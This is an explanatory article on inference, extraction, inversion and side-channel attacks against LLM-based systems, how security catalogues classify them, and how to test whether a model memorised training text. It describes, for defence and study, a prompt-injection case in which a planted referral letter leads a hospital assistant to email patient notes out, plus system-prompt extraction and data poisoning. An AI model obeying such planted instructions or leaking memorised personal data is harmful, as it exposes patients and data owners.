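# Inference and reconstruction attacks on LLM-based systems and their effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability

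## What are inference and reconstruction attacks on a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. The companies that build and run LLMs process a great deal of private material with them, such as customer emails, medical notes, users' questions and web pages containing people's phone numbers. In an inference attack, the attacker deduces a fact about this data from the system's observable behaviour. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers all or part of the data itself. Both attacks can be carried out without breaking into the system, by asking questions as any customer can or by timing the replies.

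Inference attacks work on a system that is running as its builders intended, so there is often no single fault to fix. An ordinary software leak, by contrast, can come from a faulty component that engineers can repair. For example, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM in the Middle* that problems with open-source components once made ChatGPT expose active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

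Information security protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read a piece of information. Integrity means that nobody changes data, or a system's behaviour, without permission. Availability means that legitimate users get timely and reliable access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on AI along the same lines, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. Most of the direct harm from inference and reconstruction attacks is to confidentiality. However, tampering with a model can make it leak more, and both the attacks and the responses to them can slow or shut down a service.

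### From tokens to a working system

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The clinic rang about my test", a model might assign 60% to "results", 5% to "today" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and an attacker who sends it a thousand times will see continuations that an ordinary user is unlikely to see.

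Some services also return each token's log-probability, the logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.5 for the 60% token above and −3.0 for the 5% one. Adding up the log-probabilities of a passage's tokens gives a score for how probable the passage is under the model. Many attacks use this score because models tend to give their training texts a higher probability than comparable texts from elsewhere.

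The probabilities come from the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term LLM for models with more than a billion weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages, conversations and code, and adjust the weights slightly at each step so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The weights do not store this text as a file, but some passages affect them enough that the model can repeat those passages word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is hard to test for. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on a smaller set, such as model answers that people have written or a firm's own documents. Both rounds take in private data. Wang and colleagues note that pretraining collections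 are too large for developers to audit, so personal details get in unnoticed. Firms that fine-tune a model on their own files usually choose those files because they are not public.

An LLM-based system consists of the model and the ordinary software around it. The system prompt, which holds the application builder's instructions and precedes every conversation, may contain business rules or a trade secret. The retrieval store, a document collection that the system searches for relevant passages to add to the prompt, may hold contracts or patient files. Memory keeps notes on a user from one conversation to the next. A prefix cache stores intermediate results so that the server can skip work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, and it therefore holds traces of other customers' recent prompts. Messages are encrypted as they cross the network, but their size and timing stay visible.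 The model receives instructions, retrieved passages and the user's question as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel for the confidential parts.

### What the attacks recover

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. If a model was trained on an HIV clinic's letters, finding that one man's letter was among them discloses his diagnosis. User inference tests whether the training data included a given person's writing. The attacker does not need any of the exact texts, so an employer with samples of an employee's other writing might work out that a model fine-tuned on an anonymous support forum had learned from that employee's posts. In property inference, the attacker infers a fact about the training data as a whole. A rival firm could discover, for instance, what share of a company's support tickets concern a failing battery. In attribute inference,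 the attacker already knows part of a record and uses the model to infer the rest. For example, a neighbour who knows a woman's age, street and job could work out her salary.

An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. For example, an attacker types the start of an email signature and the model completes it with a real person's phone number. Security writers also use the term for getting a model to reveal a system prompt or the contents of a retrieval store, but then the model is only repeating text from its prompt. An inversion attack recovers an input text from something computed from it. Many companies store documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and an attacker who steals only the embeddings may be able to reconstruct the sentences. A side-channel attack infers information from signals such as the sizes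 and timing of messages. Someone monitoring a wireless network cannot read an encrypted chat, but may be able to work out its topic from these signals.

There is a dispute over when attribute inference counts as a leak. If a model learns from patient records that a visible trait really does correlate with a disease, anyone can use the trait to guess who has the disease, even among people whose records the model never processed. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue that the builder of a useful model cannot prevent this, because the correlation holds for the whole population. They count as leakage only what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else. On that view, a successful attack is weak evidence of leakage until the same guess has been tested on people outside the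 training data.

### Where the attacker stands

The most common attacker is a customer who types prompts and reads text answers. This customer can roughly estimate the model's probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. If the service returns log-probabilities, the customer can get the probabilities in one query, though often only for the few most likely tokens.

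When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, score any text, send it unlimited queries that no provider sees, and inspect its internal calculations. Wang and colleagues point out that such a person has everything except the training data. Researchers call this white-box access and access through a service black-box access.

An attacker can also watch the network or share a server with the victim, without asking the model about the hidden data. An observer on the network, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless connection, sees encrypted messages go by. Another customer on the same server can time the replies to their own prompts, and a fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Some attackers can also plant documents in the system's training data or retrieval store. This is called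 poisoning, and it can make the other attacks easier.

| Attack | Least access that usually suffices | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Text answers, plus the text under test | Log-probabilities or open weights |
| User inference | Log-probabilities, plus some of the person's writing | More of that writing; open weights |
| Property inference | Text answers in large numbers | Log-probabilities or open weights |
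| Attribute inference | Text answers, plus other facts about the person | Log-probabilities |
| Extraction | Text answers | Knowing how the text begins; open weights |
| Inversion | The embedding, output probabilities or gradients (the weight corrections that training computes from a text) | Access to the model that computed them |
| Side channel | A view of the encrypted traffic, or an account on the same server | Practice recordings from the same service |

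### Hits and false alarms

A membership attack normally gives each candidate text a score, and the attacker flags those above a chosen threshold as training data. Suppose an attacker tests six letters, three that were in the training data (members) and three that were not. The members score 9, 6 and 4, and the non-members score 7, 3 and 2. A threshold of 5 catches two of the three members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 67%, but wrongly flags one of the three non-members, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 33%. Raising the threshold to 8 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 33%.

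The area under the curve (AUC) of TPR against FPR summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The six letters form nine member/non-member pairs, and the member scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

An attack with a respectable AUC can still be useless, because members are usually rare. If 1,000 of a million candidate documents are members, an attack with a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 1% flags 400 members and 9,990 non-members, so about 96% of the documents it flags are false positives. With the same TPR at an FPR of 0.001%, it would flag 400 members and only about ten non-members.

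### Before language models

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied databases that answer only statistical questions and add a small error to every answer. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple version of their result. Each of *n* people has one secret, which is whether they are ill. The attacker knows everything else about them and may ask how many people with certain features are ill, but cannot ask about anyone by name. Every answer may be wrong by up to 5% of *n*. The attacker asks about every possible group, then labels each person ill or not ill in any way that fits all the answers to within that error. The labels are correct for at least 80% of the people.

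The assignment can be wrong for at most 20% of the people. If it were wrong for more, then more than 10% would be wrong in the same direction, for instance ill people guessed to be healthy. One of the questions covered exactly that group, and the true and guessed counts for that question would differ by more than 10% of *n*. But both counts must be within 5% of *n* of the same answer, so they can differ by at most 10% of *n*.

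The attack needs 2ⁿ questions, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred people. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version that needs a number of questions proportional only to *n*, but the errors must then be well below the square root of *n*, which is 100 for 10,000 people. Larger errors do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues observe that a database could answer from a random half of its records, which would defeat this reconstruction but still expose everyone in that half. Dinur and Nissim's work led to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a result. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census after carrying out a large reconstruction exercise itself.

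The first well-known membership attack came from genetics. Studies of disease often published only pooled figures, which gave the frequency of one variant among the participants at each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome, and scientists assumed that nobody could identify an individual from such averages. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) compares a person's own value *Y* at each position (0, 0.5 or 1) with the pool's figure *M* and the figure *P* for a reference population of similar ancestry, and computes |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|. On average this is zero for an outsider and slightly positive for a participant, whose DNA has pulled *M* a little towards *Y*. A single position gives almost no evidence, but the sum over 500,000 positions can reveal whether someone took part. In laboratory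 mixtures of more than 40 people, the test found every participant without a false positive, including people who had supplied only around 0.1% of the DNA. Attacks on language models often replace the reference population with a reference model trained similarly to the target.

NIH, the US government's medical research agency, took its pooled files off the public web four days before the paper appeared (NIH, 2008). It noted that an attacker would first need a profile of at least 10,000 positions from the person's genome. NIH later returned most such data to open access in a notice titled *Access to Genomic Summary Results*. The agency knew of nobody who had matched a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show it was possible.

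Many machine-learning services returned a confidence score with each prediction, which gave attackers a new route. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked facial recognition models that returned such scores. Given only a person's name, their algorithm altered an image step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name, until a face emerged. Crowd workers then tried to pick the person out of a line-up from the image. The more skilled workers succeeded almost 95% of the time for one of the three models, and less often for the other two.

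Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked decision trees built from lifestyle surveys. These models sort people by a chain of yes-or-no questions. An older method wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year. Their new method also used the published number of respondents on each branch of the tree, and it never wrongly concluded this about people in the training data. It was much less precise for people outside the data, and by Shokri and colleagues' standard that difference in precision is the leak. The reconstructed faces are weaker evidence of a leak, because this kind of model inversion produces a likeness that fits a name but may not match any training photograph. Language model researchers use "inversion" more narrowly, to mean recovering a particular input.

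Shokri and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can only query a model can tell if a given record was in its training data. They trained "shadow" models, whose training records they knew, to imitate the target on similar data. They then used the shadow models' outputs to train a classifier that distinguishes a model's responses to training records from its responses to new ones, and applied it to the target. For models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% with Google's service and 74% with Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy against Google's was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. On Texas hospital records, accuracy exceeded 70%. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model fits its training records better than new ones, but Shokri and colleagues found that it is not the only one.

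These accuracy figures average over members and non-members, so they do not measure how well the attack works when false alarms must be rare. According to Vassilev and colleagues, shadow models do about as well at low false-positive rates as a test that needs far less compute. This test flags any record that the model predicts better than it predicts the average training record. It can be applied directly to a language model, whose log-probabilities measure how well it predicts each token of a text.

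## Where do these attacks fall under confidentiality, integrity and availability?

Security teams use several published catalogues of attacks on AI, which sort the same attacks in different ways. NIST sorts them by the attacker's aim, an academic review by the main damage done, a community list by how serious the risk is, and a database of techniques by what the attacker does.

### How the catalogues sort the attacks

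In the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues list four possible goals for attackers of generative AI. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that serves the attacker instead of its intended purpose. A privacy compromise gives the attacker unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information in the system, such as its training data, its weights or the documents in its retrieval store. Misuse enablement gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

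Membership inference, training data extraction, system prompt extraction and model extraction all come under privacy, although NIST's index of generative attacks omits model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's weights or architecture by querying it. A technique that serves several goals is listed under each of them. Prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that override its builder's, appears under all four goals.

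Moia and colleagues reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and put each threat in one category, according to the main damage it does. They list 28 threats to integrity, 17 to confidentiality and seven to availability. They class eleven of the confidentiality threats as inference, where the attacker estimates the information, and six as extraction, where the attacker obtains it directly. The inference group includes membership, user and attribute inference, and side channels such as message lengths and shared caches. It also includes recovering text from embeddings or gradients, which is a reconstruction attack in the sense used here. The extraction group includes attacks that obtain memorised training data, system prompts or copies of the model. The line between the groups is not always clear, since "user data exfiltration" counts as inference even though the attacker obtains the data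 itself.

Moia and colleagues have no separate category for misuse. They count a jailbreak, which gets a model past its safety restrictions, as a violation of integrity because the model no longer behaves as its developers intended, even if its weights are unchanged. If an attacker used a jailbreak to get someone's phone number, Moia and colleagues would classify the jailbreak under integrity and the extraction under confidentiality. NIST would classify the attack under privacy, because the attacker's goal was to get private information.

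The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, released its current list of the ten most critical risks to LLM applications in August (OWASP, 2026). The list draws on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is first and sensitive information disclosure second. Data and model poisoning is fifth, and unbounded consumption, which concerns the draining of computing resources, is sixth. Two lower entries also concern leakage. Hidden context exposure, eighth, covers system prompts, tool descriptions and other material that developers give the model but do not intend users to see. It replaces a narrower 2025 entry on system prompts, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* explains. Vector and embedding weaknesses, ninth, covers retrieval stores and memory.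 Disclosure's rank does not measure how often membership or extraction attacks occur, because the entry covers sensitive information that gets out by any route.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a database of techniques that attackers use against AI. One entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, groups membership inference, model inversion and model extraction together because an attacker can do all three by querying a model. Another, *LLM Data Leakage*, covers prompts that draw out sensitive information from the training data, from sources connected to the model or from other users.

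### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its staff. The builders fine-tuned a model on 50,000 old clinic letters and connected it to a retrieval store of current patient files. The assistant runs on a cloud server that other companies also use.

Most inference and reconstruction attacks on this assistant would directly harm only confidentiality. A temporary worker with an account could test whether a neighbour's letter from the addiction clinic was in the fine-tuning data, or get the model to complete the letter. Another customer of the cloud server could time the replies to their own prompts and work out how a doctor's recent prompt began. These attacks would not change the records or stop the assistant from working.

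The scores that Moia and colleagues gave each threat are consistent with this. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the effect of a successful attack on each of the three properties as none, low or high. They rated 16 of the 17 confidentiality threats as having no effect on integrity or availability. The exception is the theft of API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a service, because a thief can use the key to act as its owner. These scores are weak evidence because Moia and colleagues had already sorted the threats by their main damage, and they describe the scores as their own interpretation.

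Some leaks also make other attacks possible. If the assistant's hidden instructions contained a database password, anyone who extracted them could alter patient records. According to SC Media, OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden context and to keep passwords out of it. Vassilev and colleagues note that stealing a model is often a step towards attacks that require knowledge of its weights.

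An attacker can tamper with a system to make it leak data. Someone might send the hospital a referral letter that contains an instruction to the assistant, and a clerk might file the letter in the retrieval store. When a doctor asks about that patient, the model reads the instruction. If the assistant can send email, it may send the patient's notes to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated such attacks. Integrity fails first, and confidentiality fails as a result. By contrast, the temporary worker's membership test needs no tampering.

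The catalogues differ on whether poisoning the training data also threatens confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden trigger in a model, under privacy as well as integrity. They also report that an attacker can make property inference more effective by poisoning the data. Moia and colleagues found some effect on confidentiality for 20 of their 28 integrity threats, including every one that works through prompts, but none for poisoning training data, fine-tuning data, model weights or retrieval stores. They scored each threat on one imagined way of carrying it out, so the scores can leave out the risk that an attacker poisons a model first and extracts data from it later.

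These attacks usually reduce availability as a side effect. An attacker who copies the model by querying it may send so many prompts that doctors have to wait. If the hospital notices, it may limit queries, turn off the shared cache or shut the assistant down, leaving the night shift without it. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that limiting queries, or the detail a service returns, can also restrict legitimate uses.

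NIST's definition and the review's scores both leave out the harm done by responding to an attack. NIST defines an availability breakdown as an attack by someone who seeks to disrupt access, and the scores rate what the attacker achieves. The harm from a response can be substantial. When NIH took its pooled genetic files off the public web, researchers lost open access to them along with any attackers. Not every attack leads to such a loss. A hospital may never notice someone who only watches its encrypted traffic, because that person sends no queries. An attacker could also set out to disrupt access, for example by planting a document which states that the assistant is not allowed to search patient files. NIST would class this as an attack on availability.

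| Attack or response | What is at stake in the hospital | Property lost | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a patient's letter was in the fine-tuning data | Confidentiality | Patient |
| Extraction of memorised text | The letter itself | Confidentiality | Patient |
| Property inference | The share of letters that mention infections caught on the wards | Confidentiality | Hospital |
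| Inversion of stolen embeddings | Patient files in the retrieval store | Confidentiality | Patients |
| System prompt extraction | Hidden instructions | Confidentiality; then integrity, if they contain a password | Hospital, then patients |
| Timing of a shared cache | The start of a doctor's recent prompt | Confidentiality | Patient and doctor |
| Instruction planted in a referral letter | Patient notes | Integrity, then confidentiality | Patient |
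| Copying the model through queries | The hospital's investment in the model | Confidentiality; availability, if the queries slow the server | Hospital |
| Limits on the assistant, or its shutdown | Staff access | Availability | Staff and patients |
| Guess about a patient from her public posts | No hospital data | None of the three | Patient |

### Privacy and confidentiality

In the last row of the table, someone is harmed although the hospital has lost none of the three properties. Confidentiality covers only restricted information, while privacy concerns what others know or conclude about a person, however they came to it. Both are lost when the temporary worker reads a patient's letter, but either can be lost without the other.

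Suppose a receptionist pastes a patient's public posts into the assistant and asks whether the patient is pregnant. The model guesses correctly from remarks about tiredness and a cancelled holiday. The receptionist opened no restricted file, but the patient can no longer choose who knows about her pregnancy. A wrong guess could also harm her if the receptionist believed it, even though no true information would have leaked. Access controls cannot prevent either harm, because they protect stored records and the model drew its conclusion from public posts.

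The classifications do not fit inference from public posts well. NIST defines a privacy compromise as requiring unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of the system, which the posts are not. Vassilev and colleagues describe attribute inference more narrowly, as recovering a sensitive fact from the training set. Moia and colleagues list it as a threat to confidentiality whose goal is "data stealing", and rate its effect on confidentiality as high. That fits a model that reveals a detail from a patient's training record, but not a guess from public posts. Shokri and colleagues drew a similar distinction between what a model reveals about the people in its training data and what it could reveal about anyone.

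An attacker can, however, breach confidentiality without bypassing any access control. Where several customers share a retrieval system, one may be able to infer something about another's documents even when every login check works, according to SC Media. That customer sees only replies to their own questions. The inference is still a breach of confidentiality because the other customer had restricted the information, whereas the pregnancy was not a restricted fact in any system.

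Stealing a model can be the reverse case, where confidentiality is lost but nobody's privacy is. Vassilev and colleagues put model extraction under privacy, but in a footnote they define "privacy violation" here as the loss of confidential information about a model. They say that if this loss harms individuals, for example through identity theft, it may also count as a privacy event in the more usual sense. Moia and colleagues put model extraction under confidentiality. MITRE calls it intellectual property theft and raises privacy concerns only about the training data. OWASP groups it with queries that overload a service in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the previous edition of its list, and adds that copying undermines the integrity of the original model.

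Whether the theft harms individuals depends on what the model was trained on and what the thief obtains. A stolen model trained only on published recipes exposes nobody. Anyone who copied the hospital's weights would have whatever the model had memorised from the clinic letters. Querying generally yields much less. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers who queried commercial language models recovered one layer of weights and the size of the models' internal lists of numbers. An attacker might instead train an imitation on the assistant's answers, but the imitation would learn about patients only from those answers.

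The category also affects which defence a hospital chooses. Differential privacy limits membership inference and the reconstruction of individual records. Vassilev and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. They add that in several studies it failed to prevent property inference. A hospital that treated all these attacks as "privacy" risks might adopt differential privacy and still have its model extracted or its infection rate revealed.

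The type of attack does not determine how serious a leak is. Moia and colleagues rate the effect on confidentiality as low for membership inference and high for attribute inference, but they rated only technical effects, not the consequences for a particular organisation. For the addiction clinic's patients, simply learning that a person's record is in the data reveals their diagnosis.

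## When does a model's output show that it memorised its training data?

A letter that a model produces leaks training data only if it reproduces a real letter from that data. Models also invent letters and write stock phrases that any fluent author might use. To show a leak, a researcher needs evidence that the output matches a training text more closely than the model's general ability to predict text would explain.

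### Why models memorise

A model can often predict the next token from general patterns of language. For example, "results" is likely to follow "The clinic rang about my test" in almost any document. But no general pattern predicts the digits of the clinic's phone number, so training can make those digits probable only by encoding them in the weights.

Repetition strengthens memorisation, because every copy of a passage pushes the weights in much the same direction. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, 2024) tested the open model Pythia 2.8B on phone numbers that occurred repeatedly in its training data. The more often a number occurred, the more likely the model was to complete it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that many of the passages another open model, OLMo-2-1B, could continue word for word were software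 licences and other boilerplate.

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman explains why a model might also need to memorise an example that occurs only once. He considers classifiers, which give each example a label. A learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the trained model gives that label but would be unlikely to do so if trained without the example. Suppose a classifier sorts clinic letters by diagnosis, and one rare disease appears in only one of 50,000 training letters. Many real datasets have a "long tail" of such cases, which are individually rare but together make up a good share of the inputs the classifier will later receive. A classifier that ignored every one-off letter would get most of these cases wrong. There is no way to tell in advance which one-off letters will be useful, so the algorithm does best by memorising them all, including some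 that never help.

Feldman's argument is about labels, and a model could learn that a certain kind of letter indicates a certain disease without being able to recite the letter. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how well such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. If they do apply, developers cannot remove all memorisation without losing accuracy on rare cases, which are often the ones that identify a person.

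### The standard test

Cooper, in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Extracting a text from a model shows that the model memorised it, but the model may also have memorised texts that no known prompt makes it output. A failed extraction therefore does not show that the text was missing from the training data.

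Researchers usually measure extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. They call this discoverable extraction. They normally use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the model gives one fixed answer. Cooper describes 50 tokens, about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for a claim of extraction. Shorter matches may be coincidences, and each further token makes a coincidence less likely.

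Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorised. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which the first 36 tokens generated by Pythia 12B matched the training text. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step instead produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

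Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a model will produce the passage. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(continuation | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prefix and the first, and so on. The tester can get all 50 probabilities by running the model once over the true text, without generating anything.

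Small differences in token probability compound quickly. If each token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and an attacker would need roughly 190 samples on average to see it. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, and the attacker would need around a million billion samples.

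The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability P, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For the passage at 0.9 per token, about 580 attempts give a 95% chance of success. An attacker who can check guesses, for instance by trying out a card number, loses little by failing hundreds of times first.

Hayes and colleagues applied this measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, but 9.04% could be extracted with enough sampling. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy figure can also overstate the risk from a casual user, who would need more than 17 attempts per email to have an even chance of extracting as many emails from Pythia 2.8B as greedy decoding does.

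Exact matching misses outputs that differ from the original by a word or a comma, even though these outputs could still expose a person's details. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of such near-copies in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, a larger open model.

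### Why reproduction alone proves little

A chatbot will usually repeat a sentence when asked, so repeating one from a famous novel shows only that it can follow instructions. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 later ones. It reproduced 70.1% of the training passages exactly and 70.6% of the others. Someone who had tested only the training passages could have mistaken the 70.1% for a very high rate of extraction.

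The same mistake can arise in less obvious ways. One published method searches for an artificial prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues used a slightly modified version of the method on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded on an old quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt found for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark.

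Short matches are another source of error. Cooper criticises a 2026 study which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The study counted any run of five or more matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. Each prompt included a detailed summary of the excerpt, from which the model could have assembled some of the matches. The study did not run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, so it is unknown how much of the 85–90% came from memorisation.

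### The matched-control test

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each passage with controls, which are similar texts that the model cannot have memorised because they are known not to be in its training data. The tester first fixes the model, the prompts and a score, such as the probability of the next 50 tokens given the previous 50. The tester then collects controls, choosing them in the same way as the passages under test and matching their source, format and length. For a Wikipedia passage from the training data, a suitable control is a passage from an entry dated after the data was collected. The tester scores the controls and the passage under test in the same way.

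With *N* controls, the conformal p-value of a passage is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (*N* + 1)

A small p means that hardly any unseen text scores as high as the passage. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate (FPR) in advance and claims memorisation only if p is no larger than that rate.

Suppose there are 999 controls and the tester accepts an FPR of 1%. If nine controls score at least as high as the passage, p is (1 + 9)/1,000, or exactly 1%, and the passage passes the test. A tenth such control would raise p to 1.1%, and the passage would fail. The threshold is therefore the tenth-highest control score, which the passage must exceed.

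The test works because a passage that was not in the training data is like one more control. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the controls are properly matched. To test at an FPR of 0.1%, the tester would use the highest control score as the threshold. A lower rate would need more controls, because p cannot be smaller than 1/1,000 with this many.

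"Repeat after me" prompts do not invalidate this test, because they raise the controls' scores as much as those of the training passages, so the threshold rises too. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might have made the model output it.

The stated false positive rate is an average over the type of text used as controls. A model can easily continue a list of Roman numerals without having memorised it, so a test with a threshold set on ordinary Wikipedia prose could wrongly flag the list as memorised. Testing whether the model memorised a particular list would require other lists as controls.

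### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and they tested continuations of 10 and 50 tokens. The first two rows of the table use greedy decoding, and the last two use the probability of the continuation when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

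| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that the model reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate according to the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability that a passage must exceed at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the FPR | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. The model reproduced far fewer 50-token continuations, but these were stronger evidence of memorisation. The model almost never gives unseen text a noticeable probability over 50 tokens, so a probability of one in 100,000 is enough to count as evidence. At 10 tokens, many unseen continuations are so predictable that the model must be almost certain of a passage for it to count.

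Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text that had probably been available for training, which raised the threshold and hid real memorisation. Removing them increased the measured rate for 50 tokens from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest FPR the controls allowed, about 0.02%. Poor matching can instead overstate memorisation. If the 2024 entries are harder to predict because they mention new people and events, their scores will be too low, and the test may flag older passages that are merely easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching can only be a best effort.

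### Memorised text that nobody could sample

A single book has no larger population from which to draw controls. Cooper and colleagues instead compared four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with later books by the same authors. They removed any passages in which the later books quoted older works. They then took the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining 50-token passage in the later book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

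By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, although both were in the training data. The second result suggests that the method does not flag everything the model was trained on. The evidence is weaker than for Wikipedia because each threshold depends on one control book and has no false-positive rate.

Such tiny probabilities can be evidence of memorisation because there are so many possible 50-token continuations that even a sensible one is very improbable. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, 10⁻²¹, corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.38 per token. A passage from the book whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 would have an overall probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. That is nearly a million times the threshold, so the passage would count as memorised, but an attacker would need about 10¹⁵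 samples to see it.

At the threshold, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. Cooper and colleagues calculate that this would take almost seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. They therefore call a text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and someone could generate it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met this definition.

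Text that random sampling is unlikely to produce can still be extracted. Beam search keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing one token at random. With a version that uses about as much compute as 20 samples, Cooper and colleagues recovered passages, totalling 1.8% of the novel, that sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts. Beam search needs the model's token probabilities, so it mainly helps people who have the weights or a service that returns log-probabilities. Someone who already has a text can also score it directly, as in many membership inference attacks.

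### Text the model never saw word for word

Other researchers doubt that reproducing a text shows it was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and listed the 50-token sequences whose second half the models could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

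Liu and colleagues then used a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. About 1% of the sequences survived, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They also searched the training data for a random sample of the sequences that had survived the earlier exact-copy filter, and found a near-duplicate of every one. They found no case in which a model had composed a passage without a similar text or an obvious pattern to draw on.

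They also showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. They fine-tuned models on damaged copies of recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as a newspaper article and a blog post. They made up to 2,000 copies of each text, damaging them by, for example, replacing random tokens or changing capital letters. In one test, about half the tokens in each copy were random, yet even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce the original exactly. A search of the fine-tuning data for long exact matches would not have found the original text.

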